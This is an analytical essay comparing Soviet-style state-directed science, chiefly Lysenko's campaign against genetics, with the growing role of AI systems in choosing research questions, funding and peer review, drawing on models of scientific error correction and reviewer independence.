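# What state-directed science can teach about research agendas set by AI systems

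## How science corrects its errors, and which research decisions AI systems now make

State-directed science is research in which a political authority sets the questions, fills the posts or decides which conclusions are accepted. The best-known case is the Soviet Union, where the agronomist Trofim Lysenko won Stalin's backing for a campaign against genetics. Other twentieth-century cases include National Socialist Germany, wartime Japan and Maoist China. These cases interest people other than historians because in each one a government changed who made the decisions in science, and later scholars could use the records to trace what happened to scientific beliefs.

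Large language models, programs trained on huge bodies of text, can search the literature, write code and run analyses. People have also begun to let them propose research questions, screen funding applications and review papers. If a few such systems came to make a large share of these decisions, a small number of sources would shape what whole fields study and believe, as happened under state-directed science. Whether the same damage would recur depends on what caused it, which in turn depends on how science normally catches its mistakes.

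### Three decisions

In science, somebody sets the agenda by choosing the questions, somebody allocates money and posts, and somebody reviews the work. Referees judge papers, and other researchers criticise or repeat published work.

AI already carries out a lot of research, but this is separate from choosing what to research. A machine that proves a theorem on request, for example, has not decided that the theorem was worth proving. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, observe that machines can now do almost all the investigative work in mathematics and theoretical computer science. They point to the large set of new results that OpenAI released in October 2026 from an internal model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check.

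The three decisions overlap. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a researcher who wants to study AI-driven news systems in a language with few speakers. There is no dataset or agreed measure of success for this work, so any sensible panel would see a rival project on English, which already has data, as more feasible. If panels keep deciding this way, the small language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before, and panels that think they are only allocating money are also setting the research agenda.

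It still helps to keep these decisions separate, because different people usually make them and can catch each other's mistakes. That protection shrinks if one system makes them all. In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) favour building AI scientists but warn that methods become more alike when many groups query the same models. They think the risk is higher if AI also evaluates grants and papers naively, since proposals may then win by resembling past work.

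### State direction, capture and monoculture

Whether science is state-directed depends on whose judgement guides the funding, not on whether the state provides it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that it makes no difference whether money comes from a public authority or a private donor, so long as each grant follows scientists' judgement of scientific merit.

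Gordin, Grunden and two other historians (2003) draw a similar distinction in *"Ideologically Correct" Science*. They use the title phrase only for attempts by a state, or by forces within it, to transform science, in both content and institutions, as well as use it. They describe a usual sequence in which the authorities purge unacceptable scientists and institutions, recruit acceptable ones, train a new generation, and then expect the right kind of science to follow. In *Purges in Comparative Perspective*, Beyler, Kojevnikov and Wang (2005) describe the problem for the affected academies and research societies as how to admit officially mandated criteria into the running of scientific life.

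A state can also direct science without an ideology. In the Manhattan Project, the American government gave physicists a goal and a director, but no official told them what their measurements had to show. Japan's wartime military steered research through budgets and production orders without producing a distinctively Japanese science. There is no neutral arrangement to compare these cases with. An essay on the Soviet system in The Point remarks that societies always organise experts towards some goal, and that the choice of goal is usually political.

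Capture is a narrower and worse condition, in which one authority or doctrine controls posts, money, journals and teaching in a field. Soviet genetics after 1948 is the standard example. But Polanyi readily acknowledges that ordinary scientific opinion also controls appointments, journals, textbooks and school teaching. He adds that any good laboratory would severely discourage a project to retest the idea that organisms inherit acquired characters, which is close to what Lysenko believed. This raises the question of why all of science isn't captured.

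His answer is that scientific authority is "established between scientists, not above them". Each researcher can judge only a small area and its neighbours, so scientific opinion as a whole consists of thousands of overlapping judgements that no one person holds. Its standards also conflict, because they reward both plausibility, which favours conformity, and originality, which favours dissent. In a captured field, authority sits above the scientists, who cannot challenge it. This distinction seems right in principle, but in practice it is probably one of degree. Even without police involvement, a small discipline with one dominant laboratory could drift some way towards capture.

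According to Gordin and colleagues, a total, coordinated programme imposed by a state on all of science "never happened, indeed never came close". Lysenko's followers, for example, took over genetics but failed to take over physics.

The third term, monoculture, means a field in which most work relies on the same few methods, questions or tools. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) adopts Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's distinction between sameness in who does science and sameness in how they do it. The second kind can spread through software. Whoever builds a research tool must decide how to turn a question into something measurable, which sources to consult and how to rank the results. Users adopt those choices along with the tool, often without knowing that anyone made them. Researchers may then believe they are searching the whole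 range of possible answers while they converge on a narrow part of it. A captured field will tend to become a monoculture, but a field can also become one when no authority directs it and everyone in it feels free.

### Eight ways of finding errors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the idea that knowledge depends on criticism to John Stuart Mill, who argued that fallible people need open discussion, and to Karl Popper, who thought science advances as scientists show one another's theories to be untenable. This idea underlies error correction, the processes by which a scientific community finds and drops false claims. Eight of its overlapping mechanisms matter for the comparison between states and AI.

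1. *Independent choice of problems.* Researchers pick what to work on by their own judgement and adjust to what others publish. Someone who suspects an accepted result can go after it without first persuading a superior that it is suspect.

2. *Several patrons.* A researcher whom one funder or institute turns away can try another. Polanyi thought the number of funders unimportant as long as scientific opinion guided them all, so this mechanism matters most when it does not guide them, or when scientific opinion is itself mistaken.

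3. *Criticism without penalty.* Critics have to be able to speak and keep their jobs, and their colleagues have to change their minds when the criticism is good. The philosopher Helen Longino sets four conditions: places where criticism can happen, visible uptake of it, public standards, and a rough equality of intellectual authority, which people forfeit by refusing to engage.

4. *Replication.* Other researchers repeat a study, often under slightly different conditions, and see whether the result holds. They do this less than popular accounts of science suggest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by John Ioannidis and collaborators in which contradicted results lived on in the literature.

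5. *Comparison with work done elsewhere.* A whole national community can share an assumption that nobody in it thinks to question. Journals, visits and letters from people with different teachers and different paymasters can bring it into view.

6. *Tests in practice that the claimant does not control.* A seed treatment has to raise yields on farms where somebody else weighs the harvest. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, raise a modern version of the problem: when an AI agent writes its own test, a person still has to ask whether the test checks the right thing.

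7. *Training of newcomers outside the ruling school.* Students who learn from only one school inherit its blind spots. The Soviet authorities acted on this early, as Gordin and colleagues describe: research institutes could keep able scientists of doubtful politics, but only the politically reliable were to train the young in universities.

8. *Preserved minority skills and materials.* A rejected idea can come back only if someone still has the techniques, specimens, instruments or data to work on it. The bacterial explanation of peptic ulcers lost out to the theory that acid caused them, and recovered when a new staining method made the bacterium visible.

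The last two mainly help a field recover from an error after somebody has found it, so their loss is easy to miss. A field can go on publishing normally for years after the last person who could have rebuilt the alternative has retired.

None of the eight works especially well even in a free country. The physician Andrew Wakefield published his false link between a vaccine and autism in 1998, and it took twelve years to debunk. Studies of peer review document bias by gender, language, nationality and prestige, as well as disagreement between reviewers. Polanyi conceded that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but he thought the risk worth taking because the same discipline keeps out cranks. His example was a set of experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947, which, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of fission. Physicists could find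 no fault in the experiments, but they did not believe the results or bother to repeat them, and as far as Polanyi could tell, they missed nothing by ignoring them. So the fair comparison for a state, or for an AI system, is with a flawed arrangement whose parts sometimes make up for one another's failures.

### How far AI takes part in late 2026

AI systems take part in all three decisions, but to very unequal degrees. They can choose research questions unaided if people let them. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five consecutive runs in which people set the area, and agents then formulated their own questions and carried them through to revised papers with no other research input from people. After a one-sentence change to the instructions, the same model moved from computer caches and document retrieval to societal problems, where its choices clustered around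 topics with open data. Public funders are moving more slowly. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, is only exploring AI-assisted assessment, starting with a trial that compares an AI's conclusions on past applications with people's decisions. In *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, Salmon (2026) suggests that the wider reforms, which include this trial, may be the year's most consequential development in UK research. CRANE, the body responsible for one UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, went further and used AI to reject half the applications before anyone read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). After a backlash, it promised to reassess all the rejected applications (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, 2026). AI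 has gone furthest in reviewing. The AAAI-26 conference added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, according to King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). Some reviewers also use AI despite bans. In a survey after the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, 22.5% of the respondents whom the organisers had forbidden to use a language model said they had used one, Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*.

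Funders are under pressure to use more AI. It lets applicants write proposals faster than ever, and Lotz and Wenzel doubt that funders can cope with the volume unless they use AI themselves. China's natural science foundation had earlier experimented with machine learning for a smaller task, finding suitable reviewers for proposals, according to the OECD's *AI and scientific productivity*. AI's effect on hiring has so far been mostly indirect. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that if a hiring committee cannot separate a candidate's work from a machine's, it can infer less from a publication record about what the candidate will be able to do.

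### The form of the argument

The argument from these histories to AI is an analogy. In some cases, political control disabled particular correction mechanisms, and false claims lasted longer than they otherwise would have. AI systems that make a large share of the three decisions might weaken the same mechanisms, in which case false claims might again last longer.

The analogy can fail if the damage came from powers that a state has and AI lacks. A state can dismiss or imprison people, whereas a language model cannot arrest anyone, and an applicant it rejects may find another funder that uses a different system or none. If fear did most of the harm in Soviet biology, little of that history applies to AI. But fear may have done its harm only by removing independent judges, and widely shared software might remove them without fear. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) takes the second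 view. The essay predicts that once large AI infrastructure dominates science, questions outside its agenda will become harder to ask, "not by prohibition" but because work on them is slower, less visible and harder to fund, though nobody has yet observed this.

Somewhat firmer evidence indicates that different AI systems' errors are not independent. Castellacci and colleagues cite a 2025 study of leading models from four providers, which found correlations above 0.8 between the errors of pairs of models in chemistry and physics. On questions of that kind, a second company's model is a poor check on the first. However, software is easier to change than a ministry, and Heidari and Mohseni allow that more capable systems might counter the narrowing by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods.

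The analogy can also fail on the historical side. Gordin and colleagues found many cases in which ideological pressure did little harm to research, and some in which it produced good results. The histories therefore have to show which error-correcting mechanisms broke and whether errors lasted as a result, not just that a government interfered and bad science followed.

Heidari and Mohseni argue for caution about AI on grounds that do not depend on the analogy with state-directed science. They think research priorities get their authority from deliberation among the people affected, so accountable people should choose the questions even if AI chose better. They compare this to an election, where a perfect forecast of the winner would not replace the vote.

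## Theories of why many independent choosers find errors sooner

Polanyi argued for leaving research questions to people because no single chooser, however able, could match a large number of scientists choosing for themselves.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi thinks scientists coordinate their work without anyone directing them, by reading what others have found and picking their next problem accordingly. He compares them with women shelling peas, who would shell just as many in separate rooms, so their work is not coordinated. If scientists could not learn of one another's results, they would soon use up the problems they began with, and research would stop.

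He compares this to a team trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. If the organiser splits the pieces among helpers who work apart, few of any one person's pieces will fit together. If each helper gets a full duplicate set instead, the team does little better than its best member. The helpers do far better around one table, where each of them sees every piece go in and looks for the next step it makes possible. A supervisor who decided every move would limit the team to what one person can see. The comparison is mainly about speed, but it also suggests how the helpers find errors. Someone who tries to build on a misplaced piece finds that nothing fits, and can remove that piece without asking permission.

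Polanyi's main evidence against central planning is an episode that tests it poorly. In 1945, Britain's University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped compile the chemistry list and thought it vague and trivial. The Society sent its lists to the universities a year later, with almost no effect. They recommended a strong school of analytic chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, who was the professor of physical chemistry there. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own movements, but the committees that compiled the lists had no money or power to carry them out.

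Polanyi's better example comes from January 1945, when he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel what technical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. A planner who funded physics for its expected uses would have had no reason to fund Einstein. Polanyi concludes, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

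Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, points out that Polanyi's jigsaw analogy shows at most that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. Polanyi also exempts applied research, which he thinks outsiders can direct safely, but Fehér finds that he illustrates the division between applied research and other science without proving it. The sociologist Robert Merton had already shown that military and commercial problems helped to shape even Newton's work on gravitation. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but would state his conclusions more moderately, which seems right.

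### Bernal's case for a plan

Polanyi was answering the crystallographer J. D. Bernal (1938), whose essay *The Social Function of Science* became a book the following year. Bernal started from hunger, disease and war. He thought the world already had the technical means to feed everyone, and that much disease came from bad food and housing. In his view, other evils looked incurable only because nobody had paid for a serious attempt to find their causes. He saw denying money to useful research as nearly the same as starving people. The book's preface, quoted in Tyabji's *Science or Society?* (1999), calls the frustration of science "a very bitter thing" for anyone who has once seen it.

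Bernal also denied that unplanned science was free. On Tyabji's reading, he thought the people who already paid for it wanted industrial production and got research that served it. *Science Policy and Its Myths* quotes the American science adviser Harvey Brooks making a similar point, that science always has a plan, whether explicit or the result of decisions made for other reasons. If that is true, refusing to plan science only makes it harder to see who is directing it.

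Another criticism was waste. A 1939 review of Bernal's *The Social Function of Science*, published under the same title, lists complaints that it says every scientific worker would recognise. Universities had too few staff to teach and do research properly, careers depended on the quantity of publications, and the sciences had so little contact that subjects on their borders went undeveloped. Polanyi's chains of overlapping specialists should have prevented this neglect of border subjects. The Second World War then seemed to prove Bernal right, and he told a London conference in 1943 that scientists had learned for the first time how to work rapidly and effectively.

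By the 1960s Bernal had a further reason, which was that American federal spending on research had recently been doubling every four years. He thought this could not continue for long, so even rich countries would have to choose between expensive lines of work (Bernal 1966). A telescope or an accelerator needs a collective decision, and Polanyi's image of individuals following their own judgement is little help in making one.

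Bernal wanted science to be planned, but not by a dictator. According to The Spectator (1949), he believed modern research could be free and efficient only under some degree of central but democratic planning.

Polanyi and Bernal were partly addressing different questions, since Polanyi explains how researchers solve a problem and Bernal asks who chose it. One could accept Bernal's complaint that patrons neglect important problems and still agree with Polanyi that nobody should tell researchers how to solve them or what to conclude. The two men do conflict over how much a planner can know. Polanyi's relativity example is strong evidence about basic physics, but much weaker evidence against a plan to study malaria.

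### When some people should back the less likely theory

Polanyi thought that if each scientist makes the best contribution he can, the whole effort will be as efficient as possible. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed why it might not be. Eighteenth-century chemists were divided between the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a special substance, and Lavoisier's new chemistry. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favours phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all work on phlogiston in the morning and on Lavoisier's theory once the news has spread. Each chemist acts rationally, but nobody works on the theory that is only slightly behind.

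The chemist Joseph Priestley probably defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right, but Kitcher thinks both communities were better off for having a stubborn minority.

His model puts a size on the benefit. A community of N chemists wants to know the structure of a molecule, and two methods might reveal it. With unlimited effort, method I would succeed with probability p₁ and method II with a lower probability p₂. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra workers. The first few chemists add a lot and later ones add less and less. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both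 succeed, so the community's total chance is the sum of the two. That sum is largest when the number of chemists on method I is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 60 chemists, k is 0.05, and methods I and II have long-run chances of 0.6 and 0.3. The community does best with 37 chemists on method I and 23 on method II, which gives it a 71% chance of success. If all 60 choose method I, the chance is only 57%. But with the same k and long-run chances, a community of 13 or fewer should put everyone on method I.

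Dividing researchers among methods can also slow progress. On Kitcher's second curve, a method makes little progress until a critical mass of people work on it. If getting the most out of one method would take the whole community, everyone should join the better one. Bernal could have used this respectable argument for concentrating effort.

Ambition can produce some of the spread across methods without anyone planning it. If all 60 chemists use method I and are equally likely to make the discovery, each has slightly less than a 1% chance of getting the credit. The first to move to method II would have about a 1.5% chance, despite using the worse method. A funder that ranks all applications by their chance of success has no such incentive and would keep all 60 on method I.

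The model supports diversity, whether a ruler arranges it or it arises by itself, so it does not show that planning is bad. Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch who judges the merits of theories unerringly and controls the whole workforce. Such a ruler could simply order the 37–23 split, but would need to know p₁, p₂ and k, which nobody knows for an open question. A funder who admits this could spread its funding in other ways, for example by drawing lots among good proposals or making room for mavericks, who explore where others have not. In simulations by Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, mavericks stimulated the followers around them to produce more, and mixtures of the two types were ideal in many areas of research.

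### When sharing results ends inquiry too early

Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that letting all researchers see one another's results can be a mistake, whereas Polanyi thought researchers work best when they can all see one another's work. In Zollman's model, which he took from two economists, researchers choose between a familiar option and a new one that may be better. Each tries whichever option currently looks better, sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to in a network, and revises their beliefs. The new option produces evidence only while somebody is trying it, so if everybody gives up on it, a mistaken belief that it is worse can last forever.

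Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 51%. Ten clinics each try the new treatment on 100 people. There is about a one in four chance that their combined cure rate will be below 50%. If it is, and all the clinics see the combined figures and none began with a strong opinion, they will all go back to the old treatment and nobody will discover the mistake. If each clinic instead sees only its neighbours' results, a few will probably see good results and continue with the new treatment long enough to correct the rest. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections were more often right in some settings but took longer to decide.

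However, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that fewer connections help only in a small part of the model's range of settings, where learning is especially hard because there are few researchers, they collect little data at a time, and the options are close in quality. In the clinic example, if each clinic treats 10,000 patients instead of 100, the combined result will practically never favor the worse treatment, so sharing everything at once does no harm. The same is true with 100 patients each if the new treatment cures 60%.

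Zollman's result is therefore a poor basis for telling scientists to share less, since a research community usually can't tell which part of the range it is in. The value of transient diversity holds up better across different models. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes this as a period in which a community explores rival theories side by side long enough to identify the best one, then converges on it. Both the exploration and the convergence are necessary, because a field that never converges also fails to correct its errors.

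### A simulated community with an AI adviser

A tool that everyone consults could shorten that period. O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues test this idea in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (2025), with a model called an NK landscape. Each simulated researcher makes 20 yes-or-no choices (N = 20), which stand for beliefs, tools and practices. How well any choice works depends on five others (K = 5), so a new instrument might help only someone who has also changed their method of analysis. These dependencies create many peaks, which are sets of choices that can't be improved by changing just one. A researcher who accepts only improvements can get stuck on a low peak.

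The community has 100 researchers. In each round, each researcher has a 25% chance of looking at their network neighbours' choices and copying the best set if it beats their own. Otherwise they change one choice at random and see whether it helps. Earlier work by David Lazer and Allan Friedman with a similar model found that frequent copying improves results in the short run and worsens them in the long run.

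O'Brien and colleagues then add an AI that can advise on four of the 20 choices. In one version of the study, researchers sometimes ask the AI instead of copying a neighbour. In the other, they ask it instead of exploring alone. The AI also comes in two forms. A shared AI passes on the four choices of a top performer, whoever is asking. A personalised AI tries all 16 combinations and returns the one that works best with the asker's other choices.

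Communities that used the shared AI did badly and developed the monoculture that critics of shared tools expect. When the AI replaced copying, the community did well in the early rounds but then settled on a worse solution than the other communities, and its members became alike faster than researchers without AI did. When the AI replaced exploration, the community finished last at every setting.

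When researchers consulted the AI on a quarter of the possible occasions, the community with personalised AI advice beat all the others. When they consulted it on three quarters, that community also stopped improving too soon, and a mixed community, in which only half of the researchers had access to the AI, did best. The researchers with AI made large early gains that spread to their colleagues, and those without it kept exploring after the AI had run out of useful suggestions.

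The cause of the stagnation limits how far the result applies. Late in a run, the AI's advice rarely helps, so researchers turn it down, but asking for it has already used up their turn. Much of the damage in the exploration version therefore comes from lost exploration rather than sameness. If real AI tools reduce the resources experiments need enough that researchers can both ask for advice and explore, this loss largely disappears. Frequent use of personalised AI also became beneficial when O'Brien and colleagues made the landscape much more rugged (K = 10). Finally, the simulation assumes how similar the advice is, whereas for real systems this would need to be measured.

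*A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) gives a reason to expect different effects from better AI. In its economic model, questions lie along a line, and answers become less certain the further a question is from existing knowledge. AI can fill in gaps of limited width between known results, much as someone who knows a drug's effects at 10mg and 50mg can predict them at 30mg. Scientists choose how far from existing knowledge to work, and their rewards depend on how useful their discoveries are to people who use them to make decisions.

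In Gans's model, scientists ignore an AI that can bridge only tiny gaps. With a moderately capable AI, they may choose less novel questions so that the AI can connect their results to what is already known. A sufficiently capable AI leads them to choose more novel ones. Gans counts even the loss of novelty with a moderately capable AI as an efficiency gain, because decision-makers get more from each discovery. But the model assumes that AI can't work beyond the edge of existing knowledge, which looks doubtful now that AI systems prove new theorems. It also contains no false results, so it can't show whether anyone would catch them.

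### What nine reviewers are worth

Judging raises a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose n reviewers score a proposal, and each score equals the proposal's true merit plus an error. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the variance of the average is one nth of a single reviewer's variance. If each pair of reviewers has errors with correlation r, less cancels out. The variance of the average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times a single reviewer's, so the panel is worth only

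n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. With nine reviewers and r = 0.6, this is 9/5.8, or about 1.6. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. For the pairs of leading models whose errors in chemistry and physics had correlations above 0.8, the ceiling would be below 1.25, however many models a funder bought.

The same thing happens with votes. If five independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. Five copies of one reviewer are still right only 70% of the time, but they always agree, which may make them look more reliable than the independent panel. If the five share a single judgement on 60% of papers and judge the rest independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time.

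Independence doesn't make up for bad judgement. If five independent reviewers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right just 32% of the time. Human reviewers also aren't fully independent, since many of them had the same teachers and read the same journals. And a single judge can be better than a panel. An AI that was right 90% of the time would do better than five people whose majority was right 84% of the time.

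Even so, a field might not want that AI to make every decision. Imagine three funders who each wrongly reject 30% of good proposals, independently of one another. All three will reject the same good proposal less than 3% of the time. If they all use the same AI, and it wrongly rejects 10% of good proposals, then 10% of good proposals will get no funding. But separate funders also support more bad proposals. If each independently accepts 30% of bad proposals, about two thirds of the bad ones will get money from at least one funder, compared with 10% if all three use an AI that wrongly accepts 10%. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Bad projects waste money, but people can see them fail, whereas a good project that nobody funds leaves no results to check, so the funders may never learn that they were wrong to reject it.

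### Power and fear

Everyone in these models is free and honest. Kitcher's chemists can use either method, Zollman's researchers report whatever they find, and nobody in O'Brien and colleagues' simulation loses a job for rejecting the AI's advice. Bernal described real science similarly: "Not orders, but advice, determine action." That may fairly describe a good laboratory, but it doesn't explain what a planner should do with a scientist who rejects the advice.

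In a 1941 article that Olasz quotes in *The Interconnectedness of the Social and Natural Sciences*, the economist Friedrich Hayek, an ally of Polanyi, argued that planners who want to appear successful must make people believe in the plan's goals, and so must treat criticism of it as sabotage. He applied this to any consistent central planning, which goes too far, since democracies have planned large research programmes without imprisoning their critics. His argument fits the Soviet Union better. Beddelem recounts that Nikolai Bukharin, who led the Soviet delegation that impressed Bernal in London in 1931, told Polanyi in 1935 that he saw no contradiction between comprehensive planning and limited academic freedom. The Soviet state executed Bukharin in 1938. Olasz notes that Bernal stayed loyal to Soviet communism even when most of his comrades could no longer tolerate Lysenkoism.

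The scattered researchers in Zollman's model do well because they keep running their own experiments while they are out of touch with each other. A government that cuts off foreign contact and also decides which experiments researchers may run isolates them but takes away the independence that made isolation useful.

Five frightened reviewers may each still have a private opinion that is right 70% of the time, but if they all vote for the official view, the panel is only as accurate as that view. Shared software could have the same effect without fear. Frightened reviewers may still know what they think and can say so once the danger has passed, but reviewers who have always taken their opinions from the same system may not have formed any of their own.

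## Lysenko and Soviet genetics, 1929 to 1965

Fear explains much of what happened to Soviet genetics, but not how it began. The first safeguard failed in 1931, before the police had arrested anyone for opposing Lysenko. The untested claim was about a farming technique, not heredity.

### Chilled seed

Lysenko came from a well-to-do Ukrainian peasant family and studied agronomy by correspondence. In 1925 he went to an experimental station in Azerbaijan to introduce beans that farmers could sow in winter and feed to their animals when no local plants were available (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov 2017, *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*). That work led him to study how temperature affects plants, and then to vernalization, which means moistening and chilling seed before sowing. Winter wheat needs cold before it will flower, so it normally spends the winter in the ground,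 where a hard frost can kill it. Farmers who chilled the seed first could sow it in spring, avoid the frost and still harvest it that year.

The effect is real, and others had found it before Lysenko. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) lists earlier studies in the United States, Russia and Germany, none of which had found that it raised yields. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had collected seeds on five continents. He valued chilling as a laboratory tool because it could make plants from different climates flower at the same time, so that breeders could cross them. Vavilov was also the first president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (VASKhNIL), and his praise helped Lysenko's early career.

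In November 1929 four specialists in plant breeding and physiology said in a farming newspaper that vernalization was promising, but advised the authorities to test it thoroughly before introducing it widely. Nobody punished them, but the government ignored their advice. Stalin had begun forcing peasants into collective farms, agriculture was in crisis, and officials wanted quick results. In 1931 they ordered farms to apply the technique immediately.

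That order removed the most important check on a farming method, a practical test that its inventor doesn't control. It also made replication pointless, since no experimental station's findings could now affect the decision. Critics could still speak and several institutes still employed them, so most of the other mechanisms were intact, but these didn't help because the people who made the decision could ignore the critics.

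Vavilov had explained to Stalin that breeding new varieties would take up to a dozen years even with genetics, according to The Moscow Times' *Unnatural Selection*, but in August 1931 Stalin demanded that breeders do it in four. Geneticists promised varieties within four or five years, and Lysenko promised them within two or three. An official who needs grain and can't judge the science will tend to prefer the shorter promise. When Lysenko failed to deliver them, he made new promises.

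Lysenko's evidence for vernalization came from questionnaires that asked farms how their treated fields had done. He concluded from the answers that the method raised wheat yields by 15%. Without untreated plots alongside for comparison, a good summer or better soil can look like an effect of the treatment. The respondents were also under orders to use the method, which gave them a reason to report that it worked. Lysenko rejected statistics, so he had no way of correcting for either problem.

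By 1935 it was clear that vernalization took an unrealistic amount of labour and could do harm by reducing the share of seeds that germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that Borinskaya and colleagues note appealed to Stalin, who had already begun his policies of terror. It also protected the method from refutation, since a bad harvest was now taken as a sign of sabotage, and anyone who reported one honestly might become a suspect. Most of the growth in the treated area came after the method had failed. *Revelations in Science*, an article in the magazine Huxley, puts the area at 2.1 million hectares in 1935, 8.9 million in 1937 and 14 million in 1940.

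### Debates with the police in the background

In the mid-1930s Lysenko moved from plant physiology to heredity. With Isaak Prezent, a philosopher with no training in biology, he built a doctrine called Michurinist biology. It was named after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin, who died in 1935 and whose main ideas had nothing in common with it. According to this doctrine, genes don't exist and living conditions can directly change what an organism passes on, so chilling could permanently turn a winter wheat into a spring wheat. If this were true, breeders could skip years of crossing and selection.

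Geneticists fought back publicly at a week-long session of VASKhNIL in December 1936, where Vavilov and others criticised Lysenko's theories and experimental methods in detail. Lysenko's side replied that genetics was bourgeois, fascist and useless in practice, and pointed to its old links with eugenics. VASKhNIL afterwards gave genetics considerable new funds. But Lysenko's attack helped to persuade the Politburo, the party's highest body, to postpone the International Genetics Congress planned for Moscow in 1937, and the congress moved to Edinburgh. Soviet geneticists thus lost a chance to have the world's specialists judge the dispute in Moscow.

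An outsider could have seen merit in both sides' arguments. *Epilogue to Lysenko debate* (Roll-Hansen, 2010) stresses that Lysenko still had wide support from genuine scientists at the 1936 meeting, and that his rank made his claims appear as authoritative as those of his opponents. His reputation abroad for his work on vernalization lasted until well after the Second World War.

Then the Great Purge reached agricultural science. At an April 1937 meeting of VASKhNIL, the Soviet agricultural academy, Lysenko complained that the academy's leaders gave his work too little support. The state shot its president, Aleksandr Muralov, and two of his deputies soon afterwards. Between 1936 and 1938 it shot 12 of the 52 academicians on false charges. Lysenko became president of the academy in 1938.

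It is hard to say how many of these deaths Lysenko caused. The purge killed people throughout the Soviet government, including many who had no part in disputes over agronomy, and Borinskaya and colleagues say that nobody knows exactly how many geneticists and agronomists were among the dead. Lysenko's denunciations did make criticism more dangerous, whether or not they decided any particular case. From this point, the third mechanism, criticism without penalty, was largely gone.

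Public debate nevertheless continued. In October 1939 the editors of the philosophy journal *Under the Banner of Marxism* heard both sides at another week-long conference. An English-language introduction to three of the speeches, in the Marxists Internet Archive's *Genetics in the Soviet Union*, praises the organisers for hearing everyone. It also calls the verdict "most balanced", because the philosopher Mark Mitin criticised both Vavilov, for neglecting practical work, and Lysenko's followers, for dogmatism. Four months earlier, however, Prezent and Lysenko had complained to the head of the government, Vyacheslav Molotov, that Vavilov was making anti-Soviet statements and spreading the impression that the country persecuted science. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, this complaint prompted Vavilov's arrest in 1940. He died of starvation in prison in early 1943.

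Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. A former student of Vavilov's who had changed sides took over the Institute of Plant Industry, which held the seed collection, and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. At least ten of that institute's leading researchers were shot or died in prison. By the end of 1940, Lysenko and his closest allies ran almost all the main centres for genetics and plant breeding in VASKhNIL and the USSR Academy of Sciences, the country's senior scientific body. Geneticists they turned away had few other patrons, mainly some laboratories and university departments.

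### The session of August 1948

Those remaining departments were enough to support a revival. Schools and universities still taught genetics, biologists still criticised Lysenko, and the wartime alliance had put Soviet scientists back in touch with the West. In 1945 the plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who had influence in the government, asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko. Theodosius Dobzhansky, a Russian-born geneticist in the United States, translated one of Lysenko's books so that other specialists could judge it, and more than a dozen critical reviews and articles followed. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, these reviews and articles made a serious impression on Soviet officials.

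This was the fifth mechanism, comparison with work done elsewhere, and it worked for about two years. The Cold War then reversed its effect, because from the summer of 1947 Lysenko's allies could present the same foreign support as evidence of disloyalty. Geneticists who had relied on that support became easier to attack.

In October 1947, just after a famine had killed about two million people, Lysenko wrote to Stalin asking him to act against genetics. He also reported on the branching wheat he was growing from 200 grams of seed that Stalin had given him. He promised 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual yield of common wheat, although earlier attempts to farm branching wheat had failed. Stalin replied within days that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one.

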